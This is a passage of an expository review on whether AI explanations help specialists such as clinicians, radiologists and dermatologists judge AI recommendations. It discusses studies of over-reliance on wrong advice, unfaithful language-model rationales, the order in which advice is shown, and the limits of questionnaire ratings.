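Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is central to how people judge an AI system's answers. Their results fit Fok and Weld's argument but don't show how much the documents improved decisions, because every group had them. Some participants may also have relied on the explanations instead of checking the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

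In early trials, people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and limited people to five minutes per claim. When the evidence answers the question directly, a person may not need the recommendation.

People can also misjudge evidence. The researchers left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess the quality of a source from its style, and took statistics as a sign of credibility. A doctor could make a similar mistake by trusting an authoritative guideline on septic shock that doesn't cover the dose for a woman who is 24 weeks pregnant.

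### Noticing a bad explanation

Specialists who read explanations critically should at least notice when one makes no medical sense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this with a system that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses on their own, then with the system's dose, and then with its dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation so that each factor appeared with another factor's contribution. Experts reviewed the shuffled explanations to make sure none matched a rare but real situation. Nobody told the clinicians that these explanations were faulty.

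Faulty explanations reduced and even reversed the benefit of the AI's help, particularly for junior clinicians. But He and colleagues calculated benefit from both accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after noticing that an explanation was faulty could score lower. The shuffling also left the recommended dose unchanged, so a clinician who rejected it because of the explanation could have given up a good dose. The experiment suggests that bad explanations do harm, but it doesn't show whether the clinicians believed them or recognized that they were faulty.

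The study also shows how developers can make explanations more plausible without improving the recommendations. Three specialists compared two versions of the explanations without knowing which was which. In the original version, they judged 52.5% of the items fully correct, meaning that the factor, its direction and its size all made sense. In the revised version, the figure was 74.3%. To produce it, He and colleagues chose the contributions that minimised this sum:

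mismatch with the dosing model's behaviour + penalties for breaking medical rules

One patient had received 3 units of insulin before lunch instead of 6, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense. In the revised explanation, it was a reason to raise the dose.

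The penalties change the explanation but not the dosing model. If the original explanation misdescribed the model, the revision may have corrected it. But if the rise in blood sugar did lower the model's recommended insulin dose, the revision hid a mistake that the doctor needed to see. The specialists' ratings can't show which happened, because they measure only whether the explanation agrees with medical knowledge. If penalties make explanations look sound whether or not the dose is right, they bring the ratio in the odds rule closer to 1.

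In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) varied the advice and the explanation separately. They gave 136 people a short bird-identification test and used the scores to sort them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person then identified 12 birds from photographs, before and after seeing an AI system's answer. The explanation was either a sentence describing the bird or three similar photographs.

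The AI was right about six of the birds and wrong about six. In each set of six, three explanations correctly described the species the AI had named and three did not. For example, an explanation counted as incorrect if it described a grey head on a species that doesn't have one. An incorrect explanation is different from an unfaithful one, since an explanation can describe the species perfectly and still misrepresent how the AI chose it.

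Experts were better than non-experts at keeping a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was right, matching explanations helped non-experts correct their mistakes more than they helped experts. The published coefficients imply that matching made almost no difference to experts when the explanations were photographs. When the advice was wrong, matching sentences had no significant effect on how often people resisted it. Morrison and colleagues report an effect for photographs, but their description of its direction contradicts the sign of the coefficient.

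The experiment's design made matching explanations equally common with right and wrong advice, so they had a ratio of 1 in the odds rule and gave people no reason to believe the AI. The non-experts who became more willing to follow right advice when the explanation matched were therefore responding to an uninformative cue. Their habit may be reasonable outside the experiment, since a system that describes the wrong bird may well have misidentified the bird in question.

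In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler. The display showed three photographs of Tennessee warblers without naming the species. An expert could recognise them and correct the AI, but a beginner could see three birds just like the one in question and take them as confirmation of the wrong name.

### When a language model states its reasons

A language model can write fluent reasons for an answer whether or not those reasons influenced the answer. Afroogh and colleagues call a language model's account of its own output a self-explanation. They say that after-the-fact explanations in general are often unfaithful, meaning that they misrepresent how the system reached its output. They wrote a position paper and did not measure how often explanations are unfaithful.

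A developer can test a system's rationale by changing the case and checking whether the recommendation changes. Suppose someone adds a note that the senior doctor prefers 0.25, and the recommendation changes from 0.15 to 0.25. If the rationale mentions only blood pressure and lactate, it has left out what caused the change. If the rationale lists pregnancy as a factor in the dose, the developer can delete the pregnancy from a copy of the record and run the system again. An unchanged dose would be strong but not conclusive evidence that pregnancy had made no difference, because another entry, such as a note from the maternity ward, might have given the system the same information.

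Developers can also try to tie an explanation to what influenced the model. Warren and colleagues explained uncertainty using a method that first identifies agreeing and conflicting passages that affect the model's certainty, then has the model describe their effect. The results were sometimes hard to follow. For the windmill claim, one item treated the overlap between "expended to" and "invested in building" as a reason for the system to be less certain of its verdict. Some participants found these explanations difficult to understand, and one called them contradictory. Participants' reliance on the system didn't differ significantly between these explanations and ones that simply justified the verdict.

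The doctor has one patient and no time for such tests, so she should treat a rationale as an argument to check, not as a record of how the system reached its answer. She can read a guideline cited in the rationale, but she can't tell from the text whether a claim that the dose takes pregnancy into account is true.

### Evidence for and against each option

An explanation attached to a single recommendation mostly gives reasons to accept it. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, which shows the evidence for and against several options without recommending one. For the pregnant patient, it might list a high lactate level as evidence for a dose of 0.25 and the lower blood pressure that is normal in pregnancy as evidence against it, then do the same for 0.10. The doctor would have to compare the doses herself, which takes more effort. Fok and Weld suggest that this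 approach could make people less likely to settle on one answer too early.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on reports of illegal social media posts. They recruited 489 crowdworkers in Germany, who were not selected for legal expertise, and analysed the answers of 450 after excluding those who had technical problems or reported harmless posts. Participants had to find two illegal posts in a feed of 12 and choose the provision of German law that each broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a reason, another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, and the rest had no AI help. For each participant with AI help, the system was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

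| | Single suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain when the AI was wrong is large, especially given that the researchers had argued more strongly for the wrong provision than for its competitors. When the AI was right, the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. If it is real, the figures imply that the single suggestion gives better results overall once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Arguments for and against would then be worth the extra time mainly where the system is less reliable, as it may be in cases that are new to it.

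The format helped most with near misses, in which the AI favoured a closely related provision, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. This is encouraging for specialists, who are most likely to miss mistakes that look plausible. The format helped less when the AI favoured a legally irrelevant provision, because participants shown a single suggestion already rejected many of these mistakes.

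Sekwenz and colleagues call these irrelevant suggestions "out-of-scope" errors, but the term describes the AI's suggestion, not the post. In trials with these errors, nearly all participants skipped an option to route the report as out of scope. They still chose the right provision more often than after near misses, so skipping the option doesn't mean they failed to recognise cases beyond the system's limits. Sekwenz and colleagues attribute the skipping to a limitation of the measurement or the interface.

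The participants' written reasons were no better when they saw arguments for and against than when they saw a single suggestion or had no AI, so the format seems to have improved their choices but not how they justified them. Specialists might respond differently, because they can add considerations of their own. They may have to, because the system still generates the arguments. If the dosing system doesn't take pregnancy into account, its arguments for both 0.10 and 0.25 will leave it out.

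## How explanations change specialists' decisions

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare the decisions specialists make about the same recommendation with and without the explanation. They also have to score decisions about right and wrong recommendations separately. Otherwise, an explanation that only makes specialists more willing to follow any advice can appear to improve their judgement.

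### Separating the explanation from the recommendation

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 neurosurgeons on grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI system's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8 percentage point gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

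In the study's preprint, Jin and Fatehi describe choosing the heat map method from 16 candidates by how faithfully each reflected the model. But faithfulness alone doesn't help a neurosurgeon check a grade. The AI was right 88.0% of the time, and the neurosurgeons had become almost as accurate before they saw the heat map. To do much better, they would have had to spot some of the AI's mistakes, and it probably made about three in 25 scans.

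Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, they counted 23 as positive. One of their examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. The count therefore overstates how often explanations helped.

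Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, and both used designs meant to counter over-reliance, one by adding deliberate friction to the decision and the other by presenting contrasting explanations. Two others found harm, and in one of these, clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's wrong predictions. The remaining two found no effect or a mixed one.

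The review includes one test on real patients as they arrived, in which 45 emergency physicians doing their normal work received AI predictions with heat maps to explain them. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

Dermatologists gained more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. With predictions alone, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9%, which is the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless lesions. With explanations as well, they reached 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

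The explanations imitated the way dermatologists reason about a lesion. A dermatologist can check a remark about a lesion's border by looking at it, but a coloured patch on a brain scan shows a neurosurgeon only which area influenced the model. This fits the argument that explanations help when people can verify them. However, the overall figure combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's mistakes.

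### What happens when the recommendation is wrong

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, examined correct and incorrect recommendations separately. They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in 17 short scenarios. Five scenarios had no AI recommendation, eight had a correct one and four had an incorrect one. The researchers wrote the recommendations and attributed each to a different model so that the clinicians wouldn't form a general view of the system's accuracy.

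Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 for the best choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 0 for the worst. A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating for the drug she chose. Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with one of three kinds:

- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on patients' diagnostic codes;
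- four factors from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation;
- experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

Without AI help, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their scores with recommendations and how helpful they found each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Score, right advice | Score, wrong advice | Helpfulness, right advice | Helpfulness, wrong advice |
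|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| Four factors | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.54 | 3.48 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.54 | 3.36 |

Wrong recommendations significantly lowered scores, but right ones did not significantly raise them. Wrong recommendations explained with the four factors were the only combination that led to significantly lower scores than no AI. But those scores were not significantly lower than the scores with unexplained wrong recommendations, so this is only weak evidence that the factors added to the harm, and better evidence that they offered no protection.

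The rules of thumb had the highest score when the advice was wrong, but the differences between explanations were small enough to be chance. In one scenario, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. A rule about which drugs to avoid in such patients would let a psychiatrist check the recommendation, while a list of factors from the patient's history might not, which could explain the higher score.

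An overall average would have hidden most of this. With two right recommendations for every wrong one, the four conditions in the table average 0.34 to 0.37, close to the score without AI.

The reference answer is also debatable. Doctors often find an effective antidepressant by trial and error, and a psychiatrist who prefers a different drug from the one the five experts chose may have a good reason. The experiment measures agreement with those experts, so it can't show whether the patients would have recovered.

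The harm from wrong advice is clearer among laypeople. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was correct on ten of them. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar photographs or a rationale written by a language model.

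When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with rationales and 8.6 with predictions alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with rationales and 14.6 with predictions alone. Adding rationales therefore raised accuracy by 4.8 points when predictions were right and lowered it by 6.5 when they were wrong. Because most predictions were right, overall accuracy was 2.9 points higher with rationales than with predictions alone.

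If the same effects held at other levels of accuracy, rationales would stop helping once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 divided by the sum of 4.8 and 6.5). With an AI that was right only half the time, participants would lose 3.0 points by seeing its predictions alone and 3.9 by seeing both its predictions and its rationales. An explanation that helps in ordinary cases could therefore do harm where the system is much less accurate, and a test on ordinary cases wouldn't reveal this.

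The rationales rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and its rationale was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Such moles often look irregular, so the observation was reasonable, but someone without medical training had no way to know that it didn't justify the diagnosis.

### Step-by-step rationales in radiology

Among specialists, the largest reported benefit comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses. One group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken:

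- a short answer with little or no reasoning, averaging 63 words;
- a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, averaging 209 words;
- a step-by-step rationale for a single diagnosis, averaging 189 words.

Radiologists who saw the AI's rationales were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw short answers. The second difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their detailed results support that conclusion less strongly than the headline figure suggests.

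Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave a rationale and in 15 when it gave a short answer. If the two formats differed in accuracy on only one case, that case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, but probably less, because some radiologists would have solved it anyway.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, radiologists still did better with rationales than with short answers. The researchers then looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with rationales, 95.8% with ranked lists and 89.6% with short answers, and rationales had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues note that this second check leaves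 out the cases where AI support made the most difference. But in the omitted cases the formats also differed in whether the diagnosis or explanation was right, so it is hard to tell how much the presentation contributed.

The results for wrong diagnoses bear most directly on whether rationales help radiologists catch errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the ranked lists, it counts only the first diagnosis:

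| | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw rationales gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw short answers. Those who saw rationales rejected most of the model's errors, but so did radiologists who saw little or no reasoning. The evidence that rationales make radiologists more selective about advice comes from comparing rationales with ranked lists, which did badly.

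When shown rationales, the radiologists were also as likely to diagnose correctly when the rationale contained a mistake as when it didn't. They may not have noticed the mistakes, or they may have recognised the disease from the images and paid little attention to the reasoning. Either way, the quality of the reasoning doesn't seem to have determined whether they followed the advice.

The rationales may have helped partly by getting radiologists to spend longer on each case. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and the length of the AI's output and the radiologists' answers, the rationales' advantage over short answers shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. This adjustment may remove some of the real benefit, because a good explanation could work by making a radiologist slow down.

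### Why the ranked lists did badly

The lists of five diagnoses failed, although the previous experiments with arguments for and against several options gave some reason to expect good results. One of the radiology cases may show why. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed a mass behind it and many more in her liver. She had a melanoma of the eye. The short answer and the rationale both mentioned melanoma, but the list did not.

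Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can seem complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. They cite older research on fault trees, diagrams for tracing the causes of a failure, in which people overlooked causes that the diagram left out. A list can therefore help specialists choose among its options but make them less likely to think of others, which could be a serious problem in cases outside the system's scope.

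The lists also recommended one answer by putting the most likely diagnosis first, with reasons why it fitted best. Participants in the experiment on illegal posts instead saw arguments on both sides. And GPT-4's first choice was right in only 13 of the 20 cases, so the radiologists with lists saw more wrong recommendations than the others.

### Physicians who seemed to resist wrong advice

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who treat many skin complaints but aren't skin specialists. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and could enter up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without AI, the physicians listed the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time.

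*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. The detailed figures for physicians given here are from the preprint. The preprint's figures for laypeople match those in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the journal article.

The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 when they also saw a rationale. This 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points worse with rationales to about 4 points better. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, nevertheless reports that clinicians did best without an explanation.

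Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points at most, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to medical expertise, which lets physicians check the AI's reasoning against their own knowledge. There may also be a floor effect, where scores were already too low to fall much. If physicians are right in 11.5% of cases on their own, wrong advice can lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. The laypeople started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

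Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a wrong one from the AI. Suppose a patient with a rash has Lyme disease, the physician thinks the rash is eczema, and the AI's diagnosis is psoriasis. If she switches to psoriasis, she has followed wrong advice, but her score stays at zero. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

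The physicians were hesitant about right advice too. With AI help, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, far below the AI's 79%. Even if the AI was right in all of those cases, the physicians put its diagnosis first in only about 42% of the cases it got right. The right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, so they often ranked it second or third. Physicians who hesitate to put any AI diagnosis first will resist many wrong ones, but this doesn't show that they can tell which ones are wrong.

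Xu and colleagues also classified participants as "deferential" if all their right answers came from cases in which the AI was right. Medical students doing the same task were deferential more often than physicians, and participants who knew more about skin disease were deferential less often. This supports the view that expertise protects people, but the measure partly reflects diagnostic skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would misdiagnose both of two cases with wrong AI advice about 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential.

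The physicians may well have used their own knowledge to resist some wrong advice. The simulation of an intensive care ward is better evidence that specialists can do this, because the physicians there said directly whether they would stop a dangerous dose.

### Confidence and perceived helpfulness

The radiologists found all three kinds of output about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. The clinicians choosing antidepressants rated correct recommendations slightly more helpful than incorrect ones (3.52 versus 3.40 out of 5). Neither their ratings nor their confidence differed significantly between explanations, and their confidence was almost the same with correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice.

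Jacobs and colleagues also asked the clinicians how familiar they were with machine learning. Those who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug in 5% of cases, compared with 34% for those who said they weren't familiar at all. Although the more familiar clinicians used the recommendations less, they tended to rate them as more helpful and to be more confident. They also tended to have lower scores.

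*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more with explainable AI than with conventional AI. Whether the added confidence is good depends on whether it is in correct diagnoses.

The primary care physicians' results provide some evidence on that point. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI. A correlation of 0 would mean that confidence gave no indication of accuracy, and 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly. A stronger correlation could be valuable even if rationales don't make diagnoses more accurate, because doctors who are less sure when they are wrong can better judge when to call a colleague.

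That comparison is with no AI, so some of the improvement may come from the AI's prediction rather than the rationale. However, when the AI was wrong, rationales also kept physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy than the other formats did. The physicians gave few right answers in those cases, so the result needs repeating. Among laypeople, rationales instead made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

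### Whether the specialist or the AI goes first

Xu and colleagues varied the order of advice and judgement. In half of the conditions, participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the other half, they saw the AI's prediction straight away, then reconsidered their answer after the prediction had disappeared.

Seeing the AI's recommendation before deciding generally made participants defer to it more. The increase was largest among physicians who saw rationales, at 19 percentage points. Participants were randomly assigned, so skill is unlikely to explain the difference, but each combination of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. In the final round, physicians who had seen the AI first were about as accurate overall as those who had decided first.

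Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to favour the opposite order. In it, computer suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Both results make sense if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. Early advice would then be useful when the system is more accurate than the doctor, and riskier in cases the system handles poorly.

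A newly qualified doctor with her first patient in shock might therefore benefit from seeing the system's dose early, provided the system has a good record on such patients. The obstetric anaesthetist treating the pregnant woman should settle on a dose before seeing the system's. The intensive care doctor should do the same, even though her 0.10 may be wrong, because she might never think of 0.10 if she saw the system's 0.25 first, and the gap between the two could prompt her to phone the anaesthetist.

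Zewe describes a way to keep some of the benefit of both orders: the doctor first gives her own hypothesis, and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. This would suit the physicians who had missed the right diagnosis altogether, but it takes time and doesn't help a doctor who is too busy to reconsider.

The order in which specialists saw the information may also be why some explanations had only small effects. The neurosurgeons had already seen the scan and the AI's prediction when the heat map appeared, so most of them probably had an answer in mind. The clinicians choosing antidepressants saw the recommendation and its explanation together with the patient's description, so the explanation had a better chance to improve or worsen their decisions.

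### How novel the cases were

None of these experiments set out to compare familiar with novel cases. The antidepressant scenarios involved patients aged 33 to 43 with common complications. In radiology, a standard textbook covered 80% of the cases, and the rest required more specialised knowledge. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar pattern of results in the easier and harder halves of their cases, but difficult cases are not necessarily novel.

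The researchers came closer to measuring familiarity when they matched cases to the radiologists' own fields. On matched cases, specialised radiologists scored about 13 points higher with rationales, and about 8 points higher with short answers, than those without AI. General radiologists, judged on all 20 cases, also tended to do better with rationales than with short answers. The benefit didn't obviously depend on knowing the field, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two groups overlapped and saw different sets of cases. GPT-4 may also have been trained on the cases, because they came from a published quiz, although a test found no sign that it had memorised them.

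The skin conditions better match cases that are new to the specialist but familiar to the system. The AI had learned from many photographs, while the physicians could rarely name the disease. A prediction without an explanation is often enough then, because the system is much more likely to be right and the specialist may not know enough to judge its reasons. This could be why rationales added nothing for these physicians but appeared to help dermatologists, who could check them.

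Xu and colleagues also looked at the photographs with the largest gaps between human and AI performance. The AI tended to do better when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. These are selected examples, and the comparison doesn't show whether any kind of explanation helped people recognise when to overrule the AI.

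An experiment on new ideas for improving health care comes closer to cases that are new to everyone involved. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) ran it with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social innovations, and reported it in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. The 2025 version describes 48 proposals for improving global health equity. GPT-4 recommended which ones should pass an initial screening. Some screeners had no AI, some saw only its recommendations, and others also saw written reasons. A seminar abstract from UMass Amherst gives the total as 3,002 screener-proposal pairs.

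*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the paper. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with written reasons did not, even though people followed them more often. The reasons had their largest effect when the AI recommended rejection, leading screeners to turn down more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The researchers attribute this to screeners relying on persuasive text instead of checking independently.

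It matters which way a screener errs, because someone else will examine a weak proposal that she passes, but a good one that she rejects may never be looked at again. Similarly, a rationale could persuade a doctor to wrongly rule out a disease and order no further tests.

This result is weaker evidence about specialists than Wright's article implies. Wright describes 228 experienced evaluators, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute counts 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners, and according to the 2025 abstract, the people who received GPT-4's help were screeners. The researchers' emphasis has also changed since the 2024 abstract, which linked closer agreement with some of the AI's rejections particularly to recommendations given without reasons.

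The proposals also had no known outcomes, so decisions were scored against the expert panel's opinion. If the panel, a screener and GPT-4 all rejected an unusual proposal that would have worked, the rejection would count as correct.

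## What specialists' reports of benefit measure

Researchers need a reference answer to score a decision, and in novel cases they often have none. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations help in such cases may ask its doctors. Suppose the intensive care doctor fills in a form the morning after treating the pregnant woman and rates the list of factors four out of five for usefulness. She could mean that the list was clear, that she liked having it, that it made her trust the dose, that she felt she understood the system, or that she chose a better dose because of it. Only the last is about the quality of her decision, and she can't easily tell whether it is true.

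### The wording of questionnaires

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. It reports that researchers define and measure the same qualities in different ways, and that most papers focus on understanding, trust and performance.

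Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked separate questions about several of these qualities. Their participants used an AI system to judge the fat content of meals. The table sets out what a high rating on each item can support:

| Item | What a high rating supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." | The person feels that she understands | Whether she could predict the system's next answer |
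| "The AI based its decision on appropriate examples/ingredients." | The explanation seems plausible to her | Whether the recommendation is right |
| "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." | She believes the system is dependable at this task | Whether it is, and whether she follows its advice |
| "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content." | She believes the task became easier or her answer better | Which of the two, and whether the explanation or the recommendation did it |
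| A choice between two AI systems | She would rather use one of them | Whether she decides better with it |

The helpfulness item is the closest to a claim about decisions, but it covers the whole system. The intensive care doctor could agree with it because the dose seemed sensible, without reading the list of factors.

Asking specialists about different qualities of a tool also doesn't guarantee that they judge each one separately. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports questionnaire ratings from 16 hospital staff on five versions of a planning tool. Ratings of trust correlated at 0.71 with ratings of the quality of the tool's explanations, and at 0.67 with ratings of how practical it was to use. Good explanations may have created trust, but a favourable impression of the tool as a whole could have raised all three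 ratings.

### The explanation that people prefer

Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. One showed photographs of four meals the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately built in mistakes.

In the first experiment, 183 laypeople predicted what the AI would decide, a proxy task researchers use to check whether explanations give people an accurate picture of a system. Participants predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer the AI with photographs.

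In the second experiment, participants judged the meals themselves with the AI's recommendation in front of them. The preference reversed. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI with ingredient lists and 68% found it more helpful. Buçinca and colleagues then looked at accuracy:

| | Photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
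| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The difference when the AI was right could easily be due to chance, but the difference when it was wrong was significant. Most people preferred the lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them than with the photographs. If the AI were wrong half the time, as it might be in cases unlike its training data, people would at these rates answer about 65% of cases correctly with the lists and 71% with the photographs.

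Participants found the AI more helpful with explanations than without them (3.8 versus 3.3 out of 5), and they were also right more often (74% versus 68%). But between types of explanation, their ratings favored the wrong one. The crowdworkers who judged defendants in Liu, Lai and Tan's study found interactive explanations more useful, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate.

Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people do the second task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants study them more closely. If so, interviewing people about explanations can change which ones they prefer. A hospital that demonstrates explanations to doctors and asks for comments might not choose the one they would like, or benefit from, on a busy night.

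### Usefulness ratings in intensive care

Physicians in the simulated intensive care ward stopped most of the dangerous doses, and they rated the usefulness of the explanations at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Nagendran and colleagues compared the ratings of each of the four kinds of explanation with how often the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data had looked at it, and found no correlation for any of them.

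The similar past cases had a rating of only 1.4, yet physicians looked at them about six times as much as their share of the screen would predict, more than for any other explanation. Physicians may have spent a long time on the past cases and gained little because they were hard to compare with the current patient. With only 19 physicians, the study could also have missed a moderate correlation between ratings and viewing. The result shows that a high rating isn't evidence of close reading, but it doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

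Blink rates are another sign that the physicians may not have read the AI's output closely. They blinked about 24 times a minute when looking at the output and 12 times when looking at the patient, the monitor or the chart. People generally blink less when they concentrate.

The same group had earlier measured how explanations influence doses, in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients described on a computer. For some patients, the doctors had no advice. For others, they saw either what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a ranking of the factors behind them.

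The AI's doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, compared with what doctors without advice prescribed for the same patients. When a ranking was added to explain the advice, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. For the blood pressure drug, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the ranking. Doctors in training rated the rankings 2.2 out of 5 for usefulness, and senior doctors rated them 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor followed the explained advice, and the researchers conclude that self-reports may not be a valid way to assess explanations.

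That conclusion goes somewhat further than the results. On average, the doctors rated the rankings as of little use, and the rankings made little difference to their doses, so the average rating was a reasonable guide to the rankings' overall effect. Individual ratings did not identify which doctors the rankings had influenced, but that doesn't necessarily mean the doctors misjudged how useful the rankings were. A doctor may call a ranking useful because it helped them reject a bad dose, which moves them away from the AI's advice, or because it helped them accept a good one, which moves them closer to it. The experiment had no reference answer for the doses, so it can't show whether the doctors who liked the rankings prescribed better.

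### Explanations for a shift plan

Ward managers and nurses spoke more favorably of explanations in the scheduling study. The AI suggested changes to a monthly shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and one version added a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Each of the 16 participants judged six suggestions with reasons and six without. Twelve of the participants were ward managers or their assistants, with long experience of drawing up such plans.

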